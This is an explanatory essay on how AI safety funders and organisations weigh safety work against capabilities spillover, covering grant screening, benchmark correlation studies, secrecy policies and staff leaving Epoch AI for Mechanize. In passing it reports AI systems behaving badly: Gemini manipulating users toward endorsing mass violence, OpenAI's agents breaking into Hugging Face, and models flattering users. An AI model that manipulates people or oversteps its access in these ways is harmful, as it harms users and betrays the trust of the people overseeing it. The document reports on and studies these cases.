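# How AI safety funders and organisations handle conflicts between safety work and capabilities work

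## Where safety work and capabilities work come into conflict

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. It includes technical research on how AI systems behave, work on law and policy, and training people to do either. Much of it happens in nonprofits funded by grants. The field shares people, ideas and, increasingly, money with the companies that develop frontier models (the most capable general AI systems), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A foundation may find that research it funded helped an AI company build a stronger model, that a researcher it trained now works for an AI company, or that its own donor owns shares in one. Funders, research groups, training programmes and venues have developed or suggested responses ranging from screening research to charging AI companies more for a conference room. Many of these practices are not written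 down.

### Why the line is hard to draw

Capabilities work is research, engineering or business activity whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or more widely useful. Safety work is research, policy or field-building (recruiting and training people, founding institutions) meant to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI systems. A project can be both, because capabilities work is defined by its effect and safety work by its purpose.

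Safety work and capabilities work seem easier to separate in a company's budget than by their results. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a developer's use of compute (chips and the data centres that run them) into capability research and safety research. Capability research trains stronger models and runs experiments to find better methods. Safety research covers alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and testing. An hour of compute spent on one is unavailable to the other.

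Researchers first presented reinforcement learning from human feedback as an alignment method. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The method also made models much more useful, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *Alignment and capabilities* notes, though its author offers this only as a loose impression. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialised human feedback, gives safety as its motive but warns that better reward modelling (predicting which outputs people will approve of) may bring capability gains and hasten the dangers the work is meant to reduce.

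Work on truthfulness raises a similar conflict, because a model that gives more correct answers misleads fewer people but is also more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) therefore encourages safety researchers to work on honesty and on calibration, which means matching a model's stated confidence to how often it is right. The paper calls safety work's unintended contribution to making AI more powerful "capabilities externalities"; a plainer name is capabilities spillover.

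A recent example of this conflict comes from cybersecurity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its priorities AI tools that favour defenders and speed up the patching of software flaws. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that a system that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

The safety label matters because it attracts funding. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), work from safety teams or famous safety researchers often counts as safety work by default, and grant applicants have a reason to describe work that mainly advances capabilities in safety terms. Grantmakers therefore can't rely on an applicant's description to tell which kind of work they are funding.

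AI researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Defining alignment research* that the distinction is confused, because alignment and capabilities are primarily properties of AI systems, and using the words to sort research causes problems. A reply to the forum post argues that if "capabilities" means anything that makes an AI more useful or desirable, then alignment research is capabilities research by definition, but a very small part of it. The reply seems right about the definition. Classifying work by its "main effect" addresses this problem, but somebody has to judge what that effect is, usually before the work exists. A pledge that only forbids "capabilities work" leaves the signer to guess what counts. A pledge not to work for named employers is clearer but cruder, since it would also exclude safety research at an AI company.

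### Who controls what

Grantmakers decide which projects to fund, and so which ones start at all. Research nonprofits decide what to study and what to publish. Evaluators test models for dangerous behaviour and control information about particular products, and their results affect the developer's reputation. Training programmes choose which people enter the field and whom they meet there. Job boards steer applicants towards employers, and a listing can look like an endorsement. Offices and event venues decide who uses their space, which in a small field gives them control over who talks to whom.

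One organisation often holds several of these roles. BlueDot Impact began in 2022 as a training organisation; by November 2026 it had also made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million and was planning a San Francisco campus for more than 200 people, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals. 80,000 Hours runs a job board and advises people on which jobs to take. Its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker in the field. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* opens by disclosing this funding and that its author used to work at Coefficient Giving.

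Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, so older documents use the former name. For most of its history, the organisation had worked as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that it now wanted a name that suited an adviser to many donors. Its programmes became funds that outside donors can join, while the partnership with Good Ventures continued. The old name had also signalled unusual openness. In the early years, staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, which Coefficient Giving says "didn't scale well".

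### How much money there is

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours, and the total over all years was probably still under $5 billion in mid-2026. Most of the growth is very recent. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

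Manifund puts Coefficient's 2025 figure higher, at $409 million, because it adds up two of the organisation's public funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Its estimates for the larger funders are these:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mainly the money of Tuna and Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI |
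| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Advises major donors and runs its own funds |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit in its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Pools money from more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype; Moskovitz joined in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | New in 2026; Tallinn and Moskovitz are among its funders |
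| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt; its wider AI portfolio leans towards capabilities |

Including four smaller funders, the 2026 column totals about $1.85 billion, over half of it from Coefficient. This total is best treated as a rough ceiling. The bulletin's figures are often best guesses, some money is counted twice as it passes from one funder to another, and the OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November. Such totals also include some money that doesn't go to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86 per cent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to AI in 2025.

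The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the smaller funders, had made early-stage grants since 2017 but closed in August 2026 when its managers stepped back. They reasoned in *Closing the LTFF* that donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money as intended. The fund's host, EA Funds, opened a successor with a similar scope, and *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the new fund as a bet that "a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive".

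### Three routes to a conflict

*Findings that help developers.* Safety findings are usually meant to help developers. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, showed that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence while refusing the same request when a user made it directly. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge, a small funder in this field, gave FAR.AI $500,000 for further evaluations. Google's changes made Gemini safer and probably easier to sell.

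Whether that second effect is bad depends on one's view of AI progress. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, an essay from the leadership of what was then Open Philanthropy, Berger and Oehlsen welcome it because safety can make a technology more useful and more accepted by the public. They also want democracies to keep their lead in AI. Somebody who thinks AI is moving too fast would see the same effect as a harm. Automated research makes the question more pressing. A tool that speeds up AI research could serve both kinds of work, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that safety may gain less, because its progress is harder to measure.

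Some movement of people from safety programmes to AI companies is deliberate. Berger and Oehlsen list the companies, along with nonprofits and government offices, as places where the fellows they fund may build useful careers. The companies also recruit from the effective altruism movement, which urges people to give money where evidence suggests it will do the most good and which produced much of the early funding for AI safety. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for one of the movement's San Francisco conferences in early 2026. Funders encourage movement in the other direction too. Coefficient Giving thinks many staff at AI companies could do more good by founding safety projects, and offers to fund them. Conflict arises when skills, contacts or data that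 a safety grant paid for end up in capabilities work, which is the complaint against Mechanize, an automation start-up that former researchers of the nonprofit Epoch AI founded in 2025.

Good Ventures gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna says in Forbes India's *Change agents*. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) includes Tallinn and Moskovitz among founders and investors who help to build the industry and also pay for work on its effects. AI companies and safety funders sometimes fund the same work. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft alongside Schmidt Sciences as backers of the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million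 that the British government's AI Security Institute runs.

In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient funds. OpenAI brought Redwood in to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market.

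This overstates the case for Redwood's present budget, since Coefficient's money comes mostly from a Facebook fortune, but it looks increasingly accurate as a forecast. Anthropic has since listed at $1.5 trillion, which makes its seven co-founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their equity worth $112 billion, according to the figures in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety. But if even a small part does, many nonprofits that study Anthropic will have donors whose wealth depends on the company's value.

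### Replaceability

Arguments about all three routes come back to replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same job, made the same investment or sold the same service. Suppose an engineer joins an AI company and adds 10 units of progress a year. Had she turned the job down, the company would have hired the next candidate, who would have added 8. Her decision sped the company up by 2 units:

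10 − 8 = 2

The answer depends on what the other candidate does instead. Suppose he fills a post at a rival that would otherwise have stayed empty, and adds 8 units there. The industry then gets 18 units instead of 8, so her decision adds the full 10. Her move may also set back safety work. If she had been adding 5 units to it and her successor adds 2, safety work loses 3, which may matter more than anything the company gained.

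The same subtraction of what would have happened anyway applies to good deeds. A grantmaker who funds a project that another foundation would have funded next week has achieved very little. 80,000 Hours thinks this happens less than one might expect, because good opportunities are hard to spot and late money is worth less. For example, Coefficient gave a seed grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other offers, and the grantmaker thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them. Anyone who excuses a capabilities job because somebody else would have taken it should discount safety jobs the same way. Nobody can observe what the runner-up would have done, so any figure for the runner-up's impact is a guess, and people with a job offer have a motive to guess high. The subtraction is also irrelevant to someone who believes that taking part is wrong in itself.

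### The practices, and how binding they are

| Practice | What it involves | Who applies it | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Judging whether research would cause capabilities spillover, before funding or publishing it | Grantmakers, research groups | Applicants, the group's own researchers |
| Grant conditions | Limiting a grant to named purposes (a restricted grant), or requiring the money back if the recipient breaks a stated condition (a clawback) | Grantmakers | Grantees and, through them, their staff |
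| Pledges | Asking for a promise about future work | Training programmes, career organisations | Participants and alumni |
| Access limits | Deciding who may use a desk, attend an event or advertise a job | Offices, event organisers, job boards | Members, guests, employers |
| Payment rules | Refusing money, or adding a surcharge (a price above the normal one, because the customer does capabilities work) | Nonprofits, funders, venues | AI companies and their staff |
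| Donations | Expecting gifts, sometimes as offsetting (trying to make up for harm from one's work by donating to reduce the same kind of harm) | Donor communities, individuals | People whom AI companies pay |
| Disclosure | Publishing ties, or recusal (stepping out of a decision because of a tie to someone it affects) | Grantmakers, news outlets, career advisers | Their own staff, trustees and donors |

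The entries in this table include rules in force, stated intentions and proposals, which differ in how binding they are. A rule in force already binds someone. Manifund reports, for example, that Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. A stated intention describes what an organisation plans or normally does, but leaves it free to do otherwise. Coefficient said in October 2026 that by default it keeps no stake in the for-profit AI companies it invests in and gives the shares to a malaria charity; "by default" allows exceptions. A proposal binds no one until someone adopts it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* proposed that researchers demonstrate that their work improves the balance between safety and capabilities. *The Expertise Problem* includes such an analysis, but this is not evidence that any funder requires one.

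In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's operating company consulted a panel of nine outside organisations on 30 to 35 grants whose balance of good and harm was in dispute. The panel could only give advice, but the company had described it as able to approve or veto grants, and later had to correct this.

Few public rules cover these conflicts. Manifund's bulletin profiles thirteen funders. It mentions a ban on AI company money only for Astralis, and it mentions no grant terms about staff who leave for capabilities work. The bulletin is mainly for people who want to apply for money, give it or work in grantmaking, so the omission is weak evidence that no such terms exist, and private grant agreements may well contain them.

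## Screening research for capabilities spillover and limiting what is published

A grantmaker worried about capabilities spillover can reject a project or fund it on the understanding that some results will stay private, but either way has to judge the work before it is done.

### Weighing a single grant

Suppose a team asks for a grant to train models to find mistakes in each other's reasoning, so that people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't follow themselves. A model that finds mistakes is also a better product, so the grantmaker has to estimate how much the grant would help AI companies and whether the benefit to safety work outweighs that help.

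The team plans to publish a working training recipe, and the grantmaker guesses that companies using it would make general progress 5 per cent faster. If the team showed only that models miss certain mistakes, companies would still have to work out a fix.

The next factor is whether the few companies that can train a frontier model will bother to use the research, since most readers of a technical paper can't train one. A rough guess is a 50 per cent chance that they will.

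Replaceability applies to ideas as well as jobs. If somebody else would have published the same recipe 180 days later, the grant speeds companies up only during those 180 days. The expected spillover is:

0.5 × 0.05 × 180 = 4.5 days

On average, then, powerful AI arrives four and a half days sooner. In return, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that safety researchers adopt the recipe, and that it speeds up work on supervising AI by 20 per cent over the same period:

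0.5 × 0.2 × 180 = 18 days

Eighteen days against four and a half looks like an easy yes. It isn't, because the 18 days go to one branch of safety work, while the earlier arrival of powerful AI takes time away from all of it. If supervision makes up a fifth of the field, the field as a whole gains 3.6 days and loses 4.5. The grant does slightly more harm than good. Small changes to the plan or the guesses reverse that:

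| Case | Spillover | Gain to safety work as a whole | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team publishes everything | 4.5 days | 3.6 days | −0.9 days |
| The team publishes its findings but shares the recipe only with safety researchers | 0.9 days | 2.5 days | +1.6 days |
| The team publishes everything, but companies would have found the recipe within 60 days | 1.5 days | 3.6 days | +2.1 days |

In this example, limited sharing reduces both the chance that companies use the recipe, to 10 per cent, and the chance that safety researchers use it, to 35 per cent. That is a good trade-off if the recipe doesn't spread beyond the people the team shares it with.

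The last row covers an argument that applicants are likely to make, which is that the companies would soon find the recipe anyway. This is often reasonable, since the companies employ many researchers. But, as with jobs, the applicant has to apply the same argument to safety researchers. If they would also have had the recipe within 60 days, their gain drops to 1.2 days and the grant is again a small loss.

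The calculation also assumes that faster AI progress is bad. Someone who shares Berger and Oehlsen's view would consider those 4.5 days much less harmful, or not harmful at all. Nothing public suggests that any funder calculates spillover this way, and the result would be falsely precise if one did. Doing the calculation is still useful for finding which guess the decision depends on.

### What the Long-Term Future Fund's managers said

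In 2023 a prospective donor told the Long-Term Future Fund that they would have given it $300,000 to $400,000 if they had not suspected that AI safety was a front for funding capabilities work. Several of the fund's managers replied publicly, giving personal views rather than fund policy, and made little effort to persuade the donor.

One manager wrote that nobody could call a donation to the fund definitely good for the world, and that the most obvious way it could do harm was by advancing capabilities more than safety. The manager guessed that the fund was more careful about this than most comparable funders. But the managers disagreed about how much weight to give spillover. On average, they were also more hopeful than many of their critics about alignment methods for existing kinds of model, which tend to have more spillover. The claim to be more careful than other funders rested on the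 managers' own impression, because the fund had kept poor track of grants that turned out badly. It couldn't have listed its ten worst, though it was working on that.

A colleague, who had recently assessed more of the AI safety applications than anyone else at the fund, thought people overrated the problem. The colleague argued that when members of the safety community had advanced capabilities, they had nearly always done so on purpose. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for example, was not a side effect of alignment research. Research aimed at a goal might also be ten times as effective as research that helps by accident, which would make spillover small compared with ordinary capabilities work.

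The colleague allowed one large exception, applied work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. A grantmaker could fund dozens of harmless projects and still do net harm by funding one method that makes AI commercially viable. The first manager described grants as coin flips weighted slightly towards good. With enough independent grants of similar size, the overall effect should be good. But one terrible grant could outweigh the benefit of all the others, and grants that rely on the same assumptions can all fail together.

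The same manager thought it was good or even great for grantees to take safety jobs at AI companies, but acknowledged that reasonable people disagreed, and was fairly strongly against their taking other jobs there. The colleague suspected that a shortage of grants was sending researchers to Anthropic. Some people were interviewing for its capabilities teams because they wanted a reasonably secure job near safety, and the colleague thought more money would let the fund keep them independent. The first manager agreed, but with enough money also wanted to fund people to learn new skills, and expected those grants to cause more spillover. Another manager was more pessimistic about the whole field, and found it plausible that AI companies and their allies had captured AI safety and were using it mainly to build influence.

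The fund has closed, so none of this is current policy. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, doesn't appear to have a public rule on spillover or on grantees who join AI companies.

### What calls for proposals exclude

Explicit exclusions of capabilities work seem to be rare, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*, an undated list attached to a funding call on the safety of interacting AI agents, rules out "capability advancement". Work is "out of scope regardless of framing" if its main contribution is a system that performs better at some task and the safety analysis is secondary or added afterwards. This condition applies to one call and doesn't show how the foundation treats its other grants.

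The wording addresses the real problem of applicants relabelling capabilities work as safety work, but it does much less about spillover. The exclusion covers work without a clear safety motivation, so a sincere safety project can pass even if it produces a method that is useful to companies. The team in the worked example would easily pass this test. The list also excludes commercial product development but welcomes open tools, which AI companies can also use.

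Other calls screen by stating which research the funder prefers. Open Philanthropy (2025), now Coefficient Giving, described 21 technical research areas it wanted to fund. For one of the areas it favoured most, it asked for studies of models that competently pursue goals their developers tried to forbid. It didn't want studies of models that misunderstand a request or make things up, because it expected developers to fix those failures as they made models more capable. This preference is mostly a way to avoid paying for work that will happen anyway. It probably also reduces spillover, since fixing ordinary mistakes would help companies sell their models.

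The same guide also raises the opposite concern. It criticises adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave, for damaging general capabilities, and suggests that new tests record such damage. A funder who wants companies to adopt a safety method has good reason to care about this, because companies may never use a method that makes their product worse. But companies are quickest to adopt methods that leave the product intact or improve it, so a grantmaker's screening for spillover can conflict with its hope for adoption.

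### Trying to measure it

Researchers have tried to replace such judgements with measurements. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a two-step test. Researchers would first measure how much a new method improves performance on a safety goal, such as detecting unusual inputs. They would then check whether it also raises scores associated with general capability, such as image recognition accuracy or rewards in Atari games. A method that improves safety without changing the general scores counts as a clear gain. A method that improves both is harder to judge, because a more capable model can do more good or more harm.

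Hendrycks and Mazeika used the detection of unusual inputs as their example. More accurate image models are generally better at it, so a researcher can improve detection just by building a stronger model. But some methods improve detection without improving accuracy, and they wanted safety researchers to pursue those methods.

They expected researchers to object that some safety problems only appear in more capable models. They replied that plenty of neglected problems can be studied without such models, and that the rest of the field will build them anyway. They were also sceptical of teams that cite their good motives as a reason to race ahead of competitors, because staying ahead is difficult and the same resources could go to safety.

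This proposal comes close to what a grantmaker needs, but it has two gaps. The researcher can only run the test once the method exists. The test also covers only the researcher's own model, so it misses an idea that adds little to capabilities in its first paper but a great deal when a company develops it further.

*Safetywashing*, which Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote with ten colleagues in 2024, examines whether the tests that researchers use to claim safety progress measure anything besides general capability. The main analysis starts with the results of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of areas such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. It puts those results on a common scale and finds the weighted combination on which the models differ most. A model's score on that combination is its general capabilities score. This score accounts for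 about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models, so it summarises their results well.

The authors then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and compared each ranking with the one for general capability. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. The authors call anything below 40 per cent low. Two capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5 per cent on average.

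| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
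| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round a model's refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

By the paper's count, around half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely track general capability. A company can raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a bigger model, and then announce progress on safety. More capable models were also more likely to flatter users and had more knowledge of biological weapons, so greater capability does not necessarily make a model safer.

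How closely calibration correlates with accuracy depends heavily on which of its two common measures is used. The Brier score, which combines calibration with accuracy, correlated with accuracy at 95.5 per cent across chat models. The other measure isolates calibration error and correlated at 20.1 per cent. A grantmaker who treats calibration as safety work, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended, still has to ask which measure the applicant will use.

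The study compares different models on a test, which shows funders little about what a particular research project would do. A team might raise one model's TruthfulQA score without making it better at mathematics, and the high correlation in the table wouldn't show otherwise. The study acknowledges that researchers could control for this by comparing methods on the same model, but doubts the norm would last, because earlier fields drifted away from similar controls. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. The study leaves out areas without established tests, including transparency and hidden backdoors, and its models date from 2024 or before.

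The authors also draw funding advice from the results. If a safety problem shrinks as models grow, researchers should leave it to the companies and work on problems that persist or get worse. Open Philanthropy's preference for research on competent misbehaviour over mistakes rests on nearly the same reasoning. The advice is good if the trend continues, though a problem that will go away in three years can still do harm before then.

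### What later studies found

Later research supports the broad warning but makes it much harder to sort research areas into safe and unsafe. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main comparisons. Scores on benchmarks labelled as tests of ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour tracked scores on capability benchmarks more closely than one another. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

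Refusal was an exception. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on over-refusal tests, which penalise models for refusing harmless requests. A general capability score would not show this trade-off.

Desai and colleagues also found that a popular bias test, scored by accuracy, tracks reasoning more closely than it tracks other bias tests. It asks, for example, which of two people is strong when the text doesn't say. A model can get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Across a subset of benchmarks, whether another AI model marked the answers was a better predictor of which tests would agree than the property they claimed to measure. Some of the apparent overlap between safety and capability may therefore come from how researchers build tests. The study also didn't separate out general ability, which may drive scores on many of the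 benchmarks.

A smaller study found the same sensitivity within a single benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, by the independent researchers Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) on up to 22 models. One of these benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. R-Judge scores correlated with scores on a standard knowledge test at 71 per cent when they measured average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but at 16 per cent when they measured only how often a model recognised safe records as safe. The second figure had been 85 per cent on the first nine models.

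That collapse shows how small samples can mislead. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and another benchmark, a correlation of −64 per cent across seven models, also vanished when Wang and colleagues, who call all their analyses exploratory, expanded the comparison to 18. *Safetywashing* has a firmer basis, with 26 models. Its very high correlations are safer to rely on than its middling ones, which could easily shift with a different set of models.

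*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, reports almost no link between safety and general capability, with a correlation of about 10 per cent. Its measure of capability was the LMArena rating, which is based on users' votes for the answer they prefer. *Safetywashing* had classed the same rating, under its older name Chatbot Arena, as a test of alignment. Since research teams can classify the same score as either capability or alignment, a funder shouldn't rely on those labels to screen research.

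These studies are more useful for screening individual projects than for ranking topics as good or bad. A grantmaker can ask an applicant which score the project is meant to improve, and whether a bigger model would improve that score anyway. If it would, the applicant should have to explain what the grant adds.

### Whether to fund capability benchmarks

Some safety funders pay for tests of capability. A benchmark gives developers something to aim at, even though it doesn't itself make any model more powerful. Open Philanthropy has supported Epoch AI, which built a very hard mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath. Critics of this support argue that turning a task people still do better than AI into a test invites companies to train their models until they pass.

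Safety researchers can hardly dismiss the mechanism, because they rely on it. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend building safety benchmarks because a good one makes a goal concrete and draws researchers towards it. *Safetywashing* likewise describes benchmarks as a kind of competition that steers effort and money. If benchmarks can draw researchers towards work on honesty, they can presumably draw them towards work on mathematics too.

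Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations, which closed to applications in April 2025, makes the case for funding this work despite the risk of capabilities spillover. Experts disagree widely about what AI will soon be able to do. One way to make policy despite this disagreement is through conditional commitments, which require a developer to pause or add protections if its model can do some dangerous thing. These commitments depend on good tests. Open Philanthropy argues that governments, regulators and the public need reliable measurements, and that the existing tests weren't good enough. Several were already too easy, and others could suggest that a model was safe but couldn't provide convincing evidence that it was dangerous.

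There is some evidence that people use the benchmarks Open Philanthropy supports. Government institutes in Britain and the United States used LAB-Bench, which covers biology research, and Cybench, which covers hacking, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both benchmarks received money from an earlier Open Philanthropy call.

Evidence for the harm is harder to obtain. Frontier models scored under 2 per cent on FrontierMath when it first came out, and OpenAI soon reported 25 per cent for its o3 model. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to it, which makes the rise look suspicious, but o3 also scored 87.7 per cent on a set of difficult science questions where the previous best was 56. The companies were working hard to improve reasoning in general, and by September 2026 Epoch had declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated, meaning it could no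 longer separate the best models. Nobody can observe how models would have improved over those years without the benchmark.

Open Philanthropy's call put AI research and development first on its list of capabilities to test, because an AI that could do that work might speed up progress beyond society's ability to cope. It also noted that developers have strong economic reasons to improve this skill. They will therefore build their own tests whatever a charity does, and without an outside test the public would have to trust the results they report. That seems a good reason for outside benchmarks to exist, but it does little to justify giving developers all the questions.

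How a funder designs a benchmark may matter more than whether it funds one. The call sets five requirements for new benchmarks, including difficulty and relevance to catastrophe, but limiting capabilities spillover isn't one of them. Its optional extras include detailed or continuous grading, letting a model receive feedback and try again, and compatibility with common software. These features make a test more informative, but they would also make it easier to use for training a model. The call also invites research on how prompting, extra tools and further training raise performance, and it's difficult to measure those gains without learning something about how to get them.

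The call asks benchmark makers to withhold a representative set of problems when they publish. This is meant to stop answers from leaking into training data and spoiling the scores, but it also limits spillover. A funder worried about developers training towards a test could go further and insist that developers see only their scores, not the private problems. The public would still get the measurement, as long as someone independent could run the test.

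### Keeping results private

Researchers normally publish their results unless they have a reason not to, but some research groups keep theirs secret by default. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley and one of the oldest organisations in the field, announced in November 2018 that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed by default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular benefit to safety.

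MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how intelligent systems work, and it feared that success might also show people how to build them. It also worried that researchers who had to decide whether each new idea was safe to share might start avoiding dangerous ideas altogether. If everything is private by default, they can explore an idea before deciding whether to publish it.

The policy had predictable drawbacks. Outsiders couldn't check the private work or build on it, donors had to fund it largely on trust, and researchers had less to show future employers. The policy seems to have held, since the details of the main research programme have mostly stayed private. In December 2020 MIRI reported that this programme had largely failed. Other researchers know little about the approach that failed, so somebody may try it again. MIRI has since moved most of its effort to policy and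 public communication, where secrecy has little use, so the 2018 default is now mainly of historical interest.

Conjecture, a London company founded to work on alignment, published its internal policy on infohazards (information that could do harm if it spread) in July 2022. The policy sorted projects into three levels: public work, which anyone could see; private work, which stayed within a defined group such as the company's staff; and secret work, which only named individuals could see. MIRI's default mainly kept research from outsiders, whereas Conjecture's secret level could also keep it from other employees. That protects better against leaks, but colleagues who don't know about a project can't point out its mistakes.

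Conjecture released the policy partly so that others could hold it to account and partly so that they could copy it. Accountability has been difficult because there is no public record of how many projects Conjecture put at each level, or of any breach, and no outside audit seems to exist. Since the policy is about secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether Conjecture follows it unless something leaks.

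No safety funder or nonprofit now appears to have a comparably broad public policy. The remaining limits are either narrower, such as keeping test questions private, or set by AI companies. The companies' secrecy also hampers safety work, because measures that keep dangerous methods from spreading can keep out independent testers. Open Philanthropy warned in its call that outside evaluators already had too little access to models and that stricter security would make this worse.

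Selective sharing, the better of the two plans in the worked example, avoids some of this by letting safety researchers see what the public can't. But somebody has to decide who qualifies, and those researchers will still know the recipe if they later move to an AI company.

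## When grantees' staff leave to do capabilities work

Researchers who change jobs take with them the skills, contacts and reputation they built up on a funder's money, as well as private findings. The departures that people in AI safety have argued about most are probably those from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving. In April 2025 three of Epoch's current and former researchers announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work.

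### From Epoch to Mechanize

Tamay Besiroglu, Jaime Sevilla and others founded Epoch in 2022. It collects data on the chips, money and training methods behind AI models and uses it to forecast what later models will be able to do. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a public list of donations and contracts, shows that Coefficient gave it about $13.3 million between June 2022 and March 2025. All but $70,000 of this was general support, which a nonprofit can spend on any part of its charitable work. The remaining $70,000 was for improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark.

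Part of the dispute is whether Epoch was ever a safety organisation. On the same page, Epoch AI calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good for the world, and accepts that many of its projects may help to advance AI. Donors may have read different wording in 2022. But *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) quotes a similar purpose from Epoch's website at the time of the launch, which was to "scrutinize the driving forces behind AI" and forecast its effects on the economy and society. Neither wording commits Epoch to making AI safer. However, Epoch had raised money and advertised jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers would have assumed that it shared their worries about AI.

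Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded Mechanize. They said they would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy", and estimated the market at the roughly $60 trillion that the world's workers earn each year. Barnett had already left Epoch. According to Dyos, Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay there for "another month or so".

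Mechanize's product turned out to be narrower than the announcement. In 2026 the company described itself as a software company that sells reinforcement learning environments to the leading AI companies, with a current focus on software engineering. Each environment simulates a workplace in which a model receives a task, such as fixing a bug, and tries to complete it. The environment grades the attempt, for instance by running the program, and the AI company's training process makes the actions that earned high grades more likely. Over many attempts, the model gets better at the job. Mechanize doesn't train models itself, but this is capabilities work because its customers buy the environments to train better models.

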